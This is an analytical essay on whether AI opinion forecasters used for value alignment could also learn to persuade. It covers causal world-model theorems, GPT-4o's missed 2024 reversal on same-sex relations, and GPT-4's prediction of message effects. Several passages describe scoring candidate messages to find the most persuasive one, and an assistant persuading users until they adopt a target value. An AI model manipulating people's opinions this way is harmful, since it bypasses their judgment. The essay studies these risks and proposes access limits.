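# Opinion forecasting as a hidden capability for persuasion and manipulation

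## How forecasting opinion could teach a model to change it

An opinion forecaster is a model that predicts how a population's views will change. Social scientists have long made such predictions from repeated surveys, and large language models can now attempt them too. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, want to use the forecasts to decide which values an AI should serve. But a model that predicts shifts in opinion well may have learned what causes them, and that knowledge could help someone bring them about.

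### Why alignment researchers want forecasts of values

Developers mostly align a language model by collecting human judgments of its outputs and training it to produce more of what people preferred. The model's value target, meaning the set of values its developers train or instruct it to serve, is then whatever the judges believed at the time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *ProgressGym* that such judgments carry the moral blind spots of their period. Because so many people now consult AI systems, a system that repeats these blind spots to its users could entrench them, an outcome known as value lock-in. Past societies corrected some of their errors, for instance by abolishing slavery, and an AI aligned with current opinion might hinder the next correction.

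The idea that people's present wishes make a poor target is older. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrated it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but leave him without the diamond, and if he knew the facts he would ask for box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should likewise work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises the diagnosis behind this proposal, that people are often confused, biased and inconsistent, but does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint to extrapolate to.

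Nobody knows how to compute an idealised wish, or how to check the answer. Forecasting opinion is less ambitious, and the result can be checked against a later survey. That is the attraction of a recent proposal to predict American values from survey data and use the prediction as a value target. However, a forecast depends on what people will be told in the meantime. Fred's informed wish is for box B whatever anyone tells him tomorrow, but if a salesman is going to talk him into box A for good, the accurate forecast is box A. A forecast of what people will believe includes the effects of propaganda, fashion and error as well as those of reflection. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an empirical study of how people's moral preferences vary over time, leaves open which preferences an AI should follow when they change. It adds that methods which learn only from people's choices reveal little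 about how and why the preferences changed. Without that information, a change that came from reflection looks the same as one that somebody engineered.

### Trend forecasts and effect forecasts

A trend forecast predicts where opinion will stand at a later date, with no one choosing an intervention. An effect forecast predicts how much a given message or event would change opinion, compared with its absence. In symbols, let Y be the share of a population that will support some policy and X the information available today. The trend forecast is E[Y | X], the expected value of Y given X. For a message m, the effect forecast is

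E[Y | X, do(m)] − E[Y | X, do(no m)].

The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that someone sets the message, for example by deciding to run an advertisement, rather than just observing that it ran. The quantity is a treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome between people given a message and people not given it. Researchers can measure it directly with a randomised experiment. Differences between percentages are in percentage points (pp), so a rise from 40% to 43% is 3 pp.

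Qiu and colleagues' framework covers both cases where the AI can influence human values and cases where it can't. It represents those values as a state s that moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), where a is what the AI says to the human. In the PG-Predict task, the sequence of human values comes from nine centuries of historical text and a has no influence on it, so the AI only has to forecast the trend. In PG-Coevolve, a language model stands in for the human and learns from the AI's outputs, so a affects how its values change. Qiu and colleagues list accurate models of T among the components of a full solution. Because a is what the AI says to people, an accurate model of how T varies with a is a model of persuasion, even if its builders did not intend it to be one.

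Persuasion here means changing what people believe or value by communicating with them, whether fairly or not. Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, though philosophers don't agree on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* sorts accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, and describes ordinary cases that are hard for them to explain. A guilt trip, for example, is manipulative but hardly hidden from its target. An accurate forecast of a message's effect doesn't show whether the message is manipulative. If a frightening falsehood moves opinion by 5 percentage points and a sound argument moves it by 3, an accurate forecast will rank the falsehood first.

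### The argument in four steps

A model that forecasts opinion well may have a latent capability for persuasion, meaning that it could persuade people if asked or adapted to do so, even though nobody trained it or used it for that purpose.

1. Accurate forecasts across changing conditions need knowledge of causes. If a forecaster stays accurate when campaigns start and stop, laws change and news breaks, it must carry information about what such events do to opinion.
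2. Knowledge of causes allows effect forecasts. With that information, the model can compare opinion with and without a given message, including messages that nobody has sent yet.
3. Effect forecasts allow a search for the most effective intervention. Someone generates a thousand candidate messages, the model scores each one, and the message with the highest score wins.
4. A system with a channel to people can then use the winning message, in advertisements, posts or conversation.

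Whether a model can learn what changes opinions and forecast the effects of messages depends on its capabilities, whatever anyone wants from it. Searching for the most effective message also requires a user who asks for it or a training objective that rewards larger changes in belief. Acting on the result further requires a way to send messages to people. A forecaster that a statistician queries once a year has no such user, objective or channel, even if a propagandist could use what it has learned. A developer who wants forecasts without persuasion can therefore restrict who may submit candidate messages for scoring, or what the system may send to whom, without making the forecaster less accurate.

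*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on whether AI could become dangerously persuasive, argues that persuasion can be targeted better with plenty of information about the causal structure of a person's beliefs. The essay also gives reasons to expect only modest effects. Evolution should have made people hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate, and the media effects it cites are mostly small, around 1 or 2 percentage points of vote share. If no message has a large effect, searching over messages won't find one. However, those small effects came from little exposure, often minutes of television a week, and people might spend far more time than that with an AI companion or assistant. The essay also suggests that developers could build persuasive AI without an opinion forecaster, by training a system directly on the opinions people report after talking with it. At $20 an hour, $100 million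 would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations.

### A worked example

Suppose national support for a policy rises from 40% to 46% over ten years. A campaign adds 2 percentage points by changing people's minds. The other 4 points come from younger generations replacing older ones, which raises support without anyone changing their mind. If a tenth of the population dies during the decade, 25% of them supporters, and young adults take their place, 65% of them supporters, then support rises by 0.1 × (65 − 25) = 4 points.

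Suppose also that support rose the same way in the two previous decades, from 28% to 34% to 40%, with a campaign of similar size each time. A trend model that draws a straight line through those three figures correctly forecasts 46%, without any information about the split between 4 and 2. Yet only the 2 pp shows something a persuader could use. The 4 pp is useful for forecasting, but it comes from generational change, which a campaign cannot speed up.

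The split starts to matter when conditions change. If the campaign is cancelled, support reaches 44%. If it is doubled and effects simply add up, support reaches 48%. The straight line gives 46% whether the campaign is cancelled, run as usual or doubled. A forecaster that got all three cases right would have to represent the campaign's 2 pp effect in some form, and anyone able to query it about those cases could recover the effect by subtraction. Nobody could tell this forecaster from the straight line if they could test them only on the usual campaign.

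Records can also make advertising look more effective than it is. Suppose the country is divided into two equal halves. Support was on course to rise by 7 pp in one half and by 4 pp in the other, and the campaign's managers bought all their advertisements in the half where it was rising faster. The advertisements added 1 pp, so support rose by 8 pp where they ran and by 4 pp where they did not, which again makes 6 pp for the whole country. A model trained on these records will associate advertising with 4 extra points, of which 3 come from the difference between the places and 1 from the advertisements. It will forecast well as long as managers keep choosing places in the same way. But if a campaign moved the advertisements to the slower half, the model would predict a rise of 8 pp there, and the actual rise would be 5 pp. If the managers had instead chosen many small districts at random,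 the districts with and without advertisements would have had the same underlying trend on average, and comparing them would have given an estimate close to the true 1 pp.

Sociologists can partly separate the effects of population turnover from those of people changing their minds in real surveys. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, observed that public opinion can shift through turnover even if nobody changes their mind, and devised a way to estimate how much each contributes. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied Firebaugh's method to the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since the early 1970s. The share who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. The method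 fits a linear equation relating answers to survey year and birth year. Multiplying the survey-year coefficient by the years elapsed gives the change within generations, and multiplying the birth-year coefficient by the shift in the population's average birth year gives the change from turnover.

| Period | Change within generations | Generational replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 pp | +4.8 pp |
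| 1991–2002 | +9.6 pp | +4.9 pp |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 pp | +8.2 pp |

Between 1973 and 1991 acceptance rose by only 3.5 pp (the fitted components need not add up to the observed change), and a line fitted to those years would have missed nearly all the change that followed. Generational replacement was already under way and was fairly predictable from the ages of the population. Birth dates could not have predicted the turn from −4.6 to +9.6 within generations. To predict that, a forecaster would have needed something closer to causes. But the 21 pp of the last period do not by themselves show how to change opinion. They combine the effects of ageing with everything that happened in those years, from marriage laws to television to friends coming out, and Kranjac and Wagmiller do not claim to isolate any one cause.

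Attitudes to same-sex relationships are also unusual. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* examined 183 questions that the same survey had put to the same people more than once between 2006 and 2014, and found that most of the change in answers was short-lived or measurement error. According to Vaisey and Kiley's (2021) summary, about 40% of the questions showed no evidence of lasting individual change and most of the rest showed only weak evidence, but some questions on gay rights were among the exceptions. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, a comparison across several countries, reaches a similar conclusion about sensitive subjects. If adults seldom change their minds for good, a forecaster can predict much of the change in public opinion from ages alone, so its accuracy is poor evidence of skill at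 persuasion.

### What the causal world model theorems prove

Mathematicians have worked for decades on whether good performance requires a model of causes. The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, proves much less than the claim it is known for, that every good controller of a system contains a model of that system. A controller that always does the same thing can satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

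Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a sharper result. They describe the world as a causal Bayesian network: a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and for each variable Vᵢ a table P(vᵢ | paᵢ) that gives its probabilities for every setting of its direct causes, paᵢ. An agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a utility function scores the outcome. The agent's regret, δ, is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. The theorem assumes that:

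- the decision does not influence the variables on which its score depends, as in ordinary prediction, where a guess does not alter the thing guessed;
- the best decision depends on how the world's variables are distributed, so that no single answer is right everywhere;
- regret stays within δ under a very large family of interventions, namely every "local" change to any variable in the environment (fixing its value, or shifting it by a rule that ignores the other variables) and every random mixture of such changes, when the agent knows which one has occurred.

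For almost all worlds that meet these conditions, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model whose tables P′ satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

for the variables that bear on the score. The error bound γ is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. In words, the nearer an agent comes to perfect decisions across all those altered worlds, the nearer its decisions come to encoding the true causal model. How anyone trained or built the agent makes no difference.

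The proof relies on finding the points at which the best decision flips, as the campaign example can illustrate. Suppose a forecaster has to guess whether a randomly chosen person supports the policy. With probability q, some outside force makes the person a supporter, and otherwise the campaign has run as usual. If support is p without the outside force, the chance that the person is a supporter is q + (1 − q)p. The better guess switches from no to yes when this chance passes one half, at q = (½ − p)/(1 − p). With the campaign, p is 46% and the switch comes at q ≈ 0.074. Without it, p is 44% and the switch comes at q ≈ 0.107. Anyone who finds these two points from the forecaster's yes-or-no answers can work backwards to 46% and 44%, and so to the campaign's effect of 2 pp.

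Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a causal model of the environment is enough to find good decisions for any objective defined over its variables, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's error. This result matters more for persuasion because minimising forecast error and maximising support for a policy are different objectives that use the same causal information. A model that already contains this information can be switched from one objective to the other without new data.

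The theorem assumes that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment, so it can apply to opinion forecasts that the public never sees. Published forecasts may break this assumption, though *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The requirement of low regret under interventions is much harder to meet. An ordinary forecaster learns from one history, in which nobody reset variables one at a time, and its developers grade it on the next survey, so the theorem implies nothing about it. The theorem covers an opinion forecaster only if the forecaster must stay accurate under many interventions, including some, like the forced conversions in the guessing game, that no pollster will ever observe. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes still implies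 some causal knowledge, though less complete, but their theorems do not establish how much.

Allowing the forecaster some error weakens the conclusion further. When δ is above zero, the recoverable model can omit weak causal links, and messages often have weak effects on opinion. A forecaster with a permitted error of 3 pp can keep predicting 46% after the campaign has stopped, without representing the campaign's effect at all. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a robust forecaster. If the training data don't show what causes what, as with the advertisements placed where support was already rising, the model cannot learn the causes from them and will not stay accurate when the placement changes.

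A 2025 follow-up turned from prediction to goal-directed agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, in which taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the state in full, chooses without randomising and can get from any state to any other. Its goals consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and on every goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable, δ now standing for a failure rate. Anyone who can query the agent's choices can then estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

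|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method again uses switching points. It offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "at most k successes in n attempts" and "more than k", and estimates the probability of success from the value of k at which the agent's choice switches. In tests on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered models became more accurate as the goals got longer, at about the rate given by the formula, even though the agents failed some goals completely.

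The formula's precision is modest by the standards of opinion research. To tell 46% from 44% reliably, the error has to stay below 1 percentage point, and for an agent with δ = ½ the formula guarantees that only for goals of about 10,000 sub-goals. The error shrinks faster for nearly flawless agents. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to a forecaster that only answers questions, because such a forecaster takes no actions and pursues no chain of goals. It comes closer to applying to a system that developers might build around a forecaster, such as an assistant that steers a person's views over a long series of conversations. Even that system would match the theorem's assumptions only loosely, since people's beliefs are partly hidden and their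 responses change over time.

Later work has relaxed several of these conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they only partly observe, and showed that a smaller range of goals suffices. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average across tasks. Nayebi also showed that an agent performing this well must have information about the results of interventions, such as the share of supporters after a message goes out, but in general need not have information about counterfactuals, such as what a person who saw the message would have thought without it. This limit offers little protection against a mass campaign, which can choose its message on average effects alone. A more reassuring limit, which Nayebi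 also notes, is that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

### The extrapolation objection

Most opinion forecasters have never been tested in ways that require causal knowledge, so they may succeed by extrapolation. Trends persist, generations replace one another predictably, and people of a given age, religion and education tend to answer alike. A model can combine these regularities into a good forecast and still be useless to a campaign. This is also true of some of the forecasting that language models already do. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four language models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, using several kinds of prompt. For three of the four, asking in the third person how people in a country would answer gave the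 best directional match with real answers, ahead of role-play and of adapting to a user from that country. The gains were largest on conspicuous matters such as religiosity and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. A model could do this well by associating countries with values at one moment, without knowing how opinions change over time, let alone how people respond to a message.

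The objection is strong against forecasters that work in stable conditions, but weaker against those alignment researchers most want. A value target has to hold up in a future that may not resemble the past, for instance because a great many people discuss their opinions with AI systems. Extrapolation fails at turning points like the one in American attitudes after 1991, and every improvement that helps a forecaster stay accurate through such a turn brings it closer to meeting the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

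Language models may also have learned a good deal about what moves people from accounts of political campaigns, advertising and psychology experiments in their training text, without forecasting having taught them any of it. Good trend forecasts and skill at persuasion could then appear in the same model because both come from the same text. Accuracy on next year's survey cannot show whether this is the case or whether forecasting taught the model to persuade. A sharper test is to describe a randomised experiment whose results the model has never seen and ask it to predict the treatment effect. A model that only extrapolates trends could not do this, but some evidence suggests that language models already can.

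## Forecasting American values as a target for AI

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) treats alignment partly as a forecasting problem, and tests whether language models can predict American opinion well enough to help set a target for an AI's values. *Simulating Values*, a book chapter on the same experiments, makes the bolder proposal of projecting values a century ahead, to a society that has escaped scarcity and had time to reflect, and using that projection as the target. The target would be a distribution showing what share of the population holds each value system, so that an AI would avoid actions that badly violate the values of any sizeable group.

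### The survey and the forecasters

The data come from the General Social Survey, run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. For each question, Ghenis used the percentage of respondents who gave the answer he classed as liberal or progressive, excluding refusals and "don't know". Topics include abortion, marijuana, the death penalty, public spending and whether most people can be trusted. He refers to 16 variables but lists 17, and the main results table omits the question on same-sex relations, which matters most later on.

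Each forecaster receives the figures up to a cutoff year, such as 2010 or 2021, and predicts a later one. The three language models were gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with training data ending in September 2021, GPT-4o, with data ending in October 2023, and Claude Sonnet, with data running into early 2024. Claude Sonnet was used only in initial experiments because its training data might have included recent results. The sample prompt tells the model that it is a social scientist in 2021, lists years and percentages, and asks for a single number. It includes no news or description of what anyone was campaigning for.

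Ghenis compared the models with four standard methods. The naive forecast repeats the last observed figure. Linear extrapolation fits a straight line to the past. ARIMA(1,1,0) predicts the next change from the one before it, and Holt's exponential smoothing follows the trend while giving recent figures more weight. The score is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|,

where yᵢ is the survey percentage for question i and ŷᵢ the forecast, so it is the average miss in percentage points.

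### How large the advantage is

In the largest test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions from a 2010 baseline. Its mean error was 6.4 points, against 9.2 for the naive forecast, which makes it 1.44 times as accurate. Ghenis reports that it predicted the direction of change correctly for 15 of the 16 questions (94%), but his table shows two misses, which would make it 14. One of the two is the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29% in both years and so had no direction of change to predict.

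| Answer counted | 2010 | Forecast for 2024 | Survey in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Too little spending on health | 60% | 80% | 74% |
| Abortion for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Too little spending on race issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
| Opposed to the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| In favour of gun permits | 74% | 72% | 70% |

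The model's score for direction is only slightly better than a simple guess would achieve. It was right for 14 of the 15 percentages that moved, but 13 of them rose, so someone who guessed that everything would rise would have been right 13 times. For 14 of the 16 questions, its forecast is just the 2010 figure moved by 2 or 3 points. It predicted larger changes only for marijuana and health spending, and those two questions account for almost half of its total advantage over the naive forecast. It predicted that support for abortion would rise by 2 points in fourteen years, but support rose by 16.

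The test may also overstate the model's forecasting ability. The model's training text ran to 2021, so it could have included survey results from eleven of the fourteen years the model was meant to forecast. Ghenis acknowledges this contamination and says he chose only questions whose answers had changed in the past, which may also have made the models look better than they are.

The preprint gives inconsistent figures for the size of the advantage. According to the introduction, language models beat linear extrapolation, ARIMA and exponential smoothing by 2.2 times, but the results and conclusion give 1.44 times, measured against the naive forecast. The larger figure probably comes from the experiment in *Simulating Values*, where GPT-4o predicted 2024 from data up to 2021 with a mean error of 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for linear extrapolation and 10.6 for the historical mean. Dividing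 10.6 by 4.8 gives 2.2, but the historical mean is not among the preprint's baselines, and an average of five decades is a weak baseline when opinion has been rising for most of them. The advantage over linear extrapolation is 1.5 times.

The chapter gives no error for the naive forecast, which is hard to beat over only three years. On the six questions for which Ghenis prints both 2021 and 2024 figures, repeating the 2021 figure would have missed by 3.3 points on average. The comparison with GPT-4o's 4.8 is loose because that figure covers all 17 questions, but it gives some reason to doubt that GPT-4o beat the naive forecast. The figure of 1.44 is better supported, but it comes from the test that contamination may have affected.

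### The reversal that GPT-4o missed

The cleanest test used GPT-4o to forecast the 2024 survey. According to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025), interviewing ran from April to December 2024, after the model's training text ended. Ghenis gave GPT-4o six earlier figures for the share of Americans who say same-sex relations are "not wrong at all", which rose from 11% in 1973 to 42% in 2010 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o continued the steep climb of recent years and predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval of 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 54.7%. A least-squares line through the same six figures gives about 61%, and the naive forecast of no change since 2021 gives 62%. Both simple methods missed by 6 or 7 points, while GPT-4o missed by 14.

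It was also far too confident. Across the study, the 90% intervals from both language models and baselines contained the true figure only about 40–50% of the time. When Ghenis asked GPT-4o for percentiles instead, its 80% intervals contained the true figure 59% of the time. He then widened them by 21%, but he chose that figure using the same 2024 results, so nobody knows whether the wider intervals would be well calibrated for another year. One of them, for support for legal marijuana in 2100, runs from 57% to 103%, which is impossible for a share of people.

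Part of the fall may come from how people answered. Interviewers asked the questions face to face until the pandemic pushed the 2021 survey online, and people may be franker about sensitive subjects on a web form. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that any change since 2021 may partly reflect the new methods. But the 2024 survey repeated the design of 2022, and acceptance fell from 61% to 55% between those two surveys, so the change of method cannot be the whole explanation. The percentages in the preprint match the raw counts in *homosex*, a table of answers to this question by year, so they appear to be unweighted, and differences in who took part could also account for some of the fall. (In the book chapter the 2022 figure is 72%, which turns the fall into 17 points. The raw counts give 61%.)

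Other surveys suggest the reversal is real. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, and was 62% in May 2026. Most of the decline was among Republicans. Results from volunteers who take bias tests on the Project Implicit website show a similar change. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* found that trends in 2017–2020 had largely followed forecasts made from the previous decade's data. Researchers expected bias to keep falling, but *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024* found that the decline had stalled or reversed among 2.5 million new respondents. A trend method can thus forecast well for several years without containing any information about what would end the trend.

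Generational replacement cannot explain the fall. In the General Social Survey, acceptance dropped by 7 to 10 points in every age group between 2021 and 2024, including 10 points among people under 30. Ghenis suggests a backlash, in which the gains of gay and transgender people provoked their opponents to organise. Even with the data in hand, the cause is open to dispute. Survey Center on American Life (2026) considers both Donald Trump and Joe Biden as possible causes, but notes limited evidence that Trump's first term had an effect, since acceptance peaked at the end of it.

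### Newer models and other countries

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might do better. In two tests from autumn 2026, models had to reconstruct changes that had already happened, which should be easier than forecasting because the results may be in their training text.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries in the World Values Survey. The models estimated how each population had answered ten questions in each survey year, and the researchers plotted the real and estimated answers on the same map of values. All four models placed countries fairly close to their most recent positions. But in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the typical movement in the models' answers was only 45% to 68% as large as the real movement. Since most countries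 had moved towards secular and self-expressive values, a model could get the direction right without any information about a particular country. To check, the researchers shuffled each model's estimated changes between periods. If the estimates reflected when a country changed, shuffling should make them match the real record less well. Only Gemini's estimates showed this result in every version of the test.

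Six of the countries had reversed direction. Daryani and colleagues counted a model as reproducing a reversal if its path turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. This happened in 4 of 24 cases.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of six models on 10,360 pairs of surveys, each pair asking the same question in the same country in two different years. Where opinion had shifted appreciably, a model's estimates for the two years were each closer to the correct year's result than to the other's in only 9–15% of cases. Usually both were closer to the same year's result. For large shifts, the models got the direction right 82–94% of the time on family and priorities in life, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

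Models do not reliably get the level of opinion right either. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared polls with daily predictions that nine model configurations made during the 2024 presidential campaign. All nine overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris, typically by 10 to 15 points, and internet access did not consistently help. These were older models answering simple questions, so the result does not show the limit of what forecasters can do. *Debiasing International Attitudes* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate how attitudes between the United States and China changed from year to year. The simulated attitudes followed the real decline but, without correction, were much more negative.

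Most of these errors are to be expected from extrapolation. A forecaster that underestimates change, misses reversals and does no better than chance on democracy would be little help to a propagandist and a poor guide to future values.

### What a better forecaster would have to learn

The naive and straight-line forecasts use no knowledge of causes, yet they did better than GPT-4o on same-sex relations. Ghenis concludes that value forecasting may need to predict turning points, where progress in one direction provokes organised resistance. To predict the 2024 reversal, a model would have needed some idea of which events and arguments would turn people against same-sex relations, how strongly, and in which groups. The same information would help anyone who wanted to cause or prevent another reversal. The improvements that would make a forecaster more useful for setting value targets are therefore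 the ones most likely to teach it persuasion. This is an inference from the errors the study found, since Ghenis did not test whether any model could persuade, and a model's failure to predict a reversal is no evidence that it knows how to cause one.

Some improvements would be harmless. For example, a forecaster could learn from many countries and decades that long rises often stall, and widen its intervals to match. That would have made GPT-4o less overconfident without teaching it anything about messages, but it would not have shown when acceptance would fall, or by how much.

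Ghenis also proposes replacing dates with conditions. Developers would ask what people would think given material abundance, good information, time to deliberate and no political manipulation, rather than what they will think in 2050. This is a better question for a value target because it is meant to exclude the influences that make a plain forecast a bad guide, but answering it requires much more causal knowledge. Suppose a model estimated that 63% of Americans would have accepted same-sex relations in 2024 if politicians had not fought over the subject. The survey figure was 55%, so by the model's estimate the fight lowered acceptance by 8 points. A user could then ask about 2024 without the television advertisements, or without the speeches of one party's leaders, and calculate the effect of each in the same way. If the model's answers were correct, the user would learn how much each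 form of political manipulation changes opinion.

Some conditions would help a persuader more than others. Knowing the effect of abundance is of little use, since no message makes people rich. Ghenis suggests estimating this effect from the gap between income groups: 43% of the poorest quarter of respondents accept same-sex relations, compared with 67% of the richest. He concedes that education and city life may explain part of the gap. If they do, making everyone richer would not raise acceptance to 67%. The same error makes advertisements look more effective than they are when they are bought where support is already rising. Estimating the effect from income gaps teaches a model little about persuasion, but it may also give the wrong target.

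Conditional forecasts lose much of what made forecasting attractive, because nobody can check them by surveying an America of 2024 without its political fights. Randomised experiments could check only parts of the answer, such as the effect of one advertisement or one day of deliberation. Even conditional forecasts that are easier to check have gone unchecked. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, an earlier exercise in which language models forecast the consequences of different election results, the same author knew of no study comparing such forecasts with what happened.

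### Why accuracy does not show endorsement

The error formula compares a forecast with people's survey answers, regardless of why they gave them. Suppose that careful reflection would bring support for some policy to 60%, but a propaganda campaign will hold it at 50%. A forecaster that predicts the outcome of reflection misses by 10 points, while one that has learned how propaganda works predicts 50% and makes no error. Selecting or training forecasters on historical accuracy therefore favors the second one. Advertising and status pressure, when people adopt the opinions of those they want to impress, affect the score in the same way. A model with an excellent score over fifty years may have learned which arguments people find convincing on reflection, or it may have learned a lot about how fashion and fear shape opinions.

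*Simulating Values* raises a version of this problem when it argues against relying on surveys of present opinion because people's answers reflect "momentary framing, media influence, tribal signaling". But the forecaster has to match the same kind of answers, collected in later years. Looking further ahead filters out these influences only if they cancel out over time, which the study does not test.

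Ghenis treats the 48-year rise as the signal and the 2024 reversal as probable noise, citing the polarised election year and the change in survey method. The election year is harder to sustain as an explanation because acceptance in Gallup's surveys was even lower in 2026. If political mobilisation is a reason to discount the fall, it is also a reason to discount some of the rise, which campaigners, judges and television writers worked for decades to bring about. One could argue that only the rise deserves weight, because it came from people getting to know their gay neighbours while the fall came from scaremongering. That may well be right, but it is a moral judgment about which influences are legitimate, and a forecasting score cannot justify it. GPT-4o's long-range forecast puts acceptance at 66% in 2030 and 80% in 2100. A developer who took the 80% as a target would be making a similar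 moral judgment without arguing for it.

### Whether the proposed limits meet the worry

Ghenis accepts that accurately forecasting what people would come to endorse does not justify building an AI to pursue it. In his view, forecasts should inform democratic decisions alongside present preferences and philosophical argument. Developers should disclose their methods and the conditions they assumed, check forecasts publicly against new surveys, and give people a way to appeal. Without a democratic mandate, nobody should use a forecast to override what people explicitly want now.

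These limits largely answer the objection about endorsement. If a forecast is only one piece of evidence in a public argument, it matters less that propaganda helped shape it, provided that somebody points this out. The limits do much less about dual use, because they govern what developers and officials may do with a forecast, while the danger lies in what someone could ask the model. For example, while a legislature openly debated the figure for 2050, a campaign consultant could ask the same model how to provoke a backlash by spring.

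The rule against overriding present preferences also doesn't stop an assistant from persuading people to adopt the forecast values. If its developers aim at 80% acceptance and it persuades users until 80% agree, present preferences match the target and no mandate is needed. Protecting what people want now would require a further rule on how far the AI may influence their preferences.

*Simulating Values* concedes that forecasts could help people who want to speed up or prevent a change in values, but replies that the same is true of all social science and that "Understanding doesn't mandate manipulation." The comparison is fair for the forecasters in these experiments, since they offer a campaigner little beyond the published survey figures. It would be less fair for a model that answered conditional questions well, because a user could ask it about thousands of campaigns in an afternoon,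 while a social scientist may spend a year measuring the effect of one.

Restricting what people may ask would help here too. Operators of such a model could publish its answers for a few broad conditions, such as abundance or longer deliberation, and refuse questions about particular messages and campaigns. But anyone with unrestricted access to the model could still ask those questions.

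## Predicting which messages change people's minds

Language models have a mixed record at forecasting trends in values, but they are better at predicting the effect of a given message. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a large archive of randomised experiments. They released a preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, in 2024, and *Nature* published a larger version in 2026 with Ashokkumar as lead author.

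### How GPT-4 forecast the experiments

The *Nature* version covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to read different texts and then asked everyone the same questions. The researchers preregistered their plans, committing in advance to what they would measure, so the archive is less likely to contain only favorable results.

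To forecast an experiment, Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short profile of an imaginary participant, the text that people in one condition had read, and the survey question. GPT-4 then estimated how that person would answer. They repeated this for many profiles and for every condition, and averaged the simulated answers within each condition. If ȳ(m) is the average simulated answer after message m, the effect forecast is

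ȳ(m) − ȳ(no message).

For example, if simulated Americans average 58 on a 100-point scale of support without the message and 62 with it, the forecast is a rise of 4 points. The researchers get the effect by subtraction, so they don't need to ask GPT-4 how persuasive the message is.

The preprint used an earlier archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The forecasts correlated with the real effects at r = 0.85 overall and at r = 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 wasn't just recalling published results. The *Nature* version again found a strong correlation, including for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, and the forecasts were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people. Prominent models with publicly downloadable weights also did well.

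The sizes of the predicted effects were much less accurate. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the *Nature* paper, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the actual ones. This kind of error doesn't lower a correlation. If three messages have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still a perfect 1.

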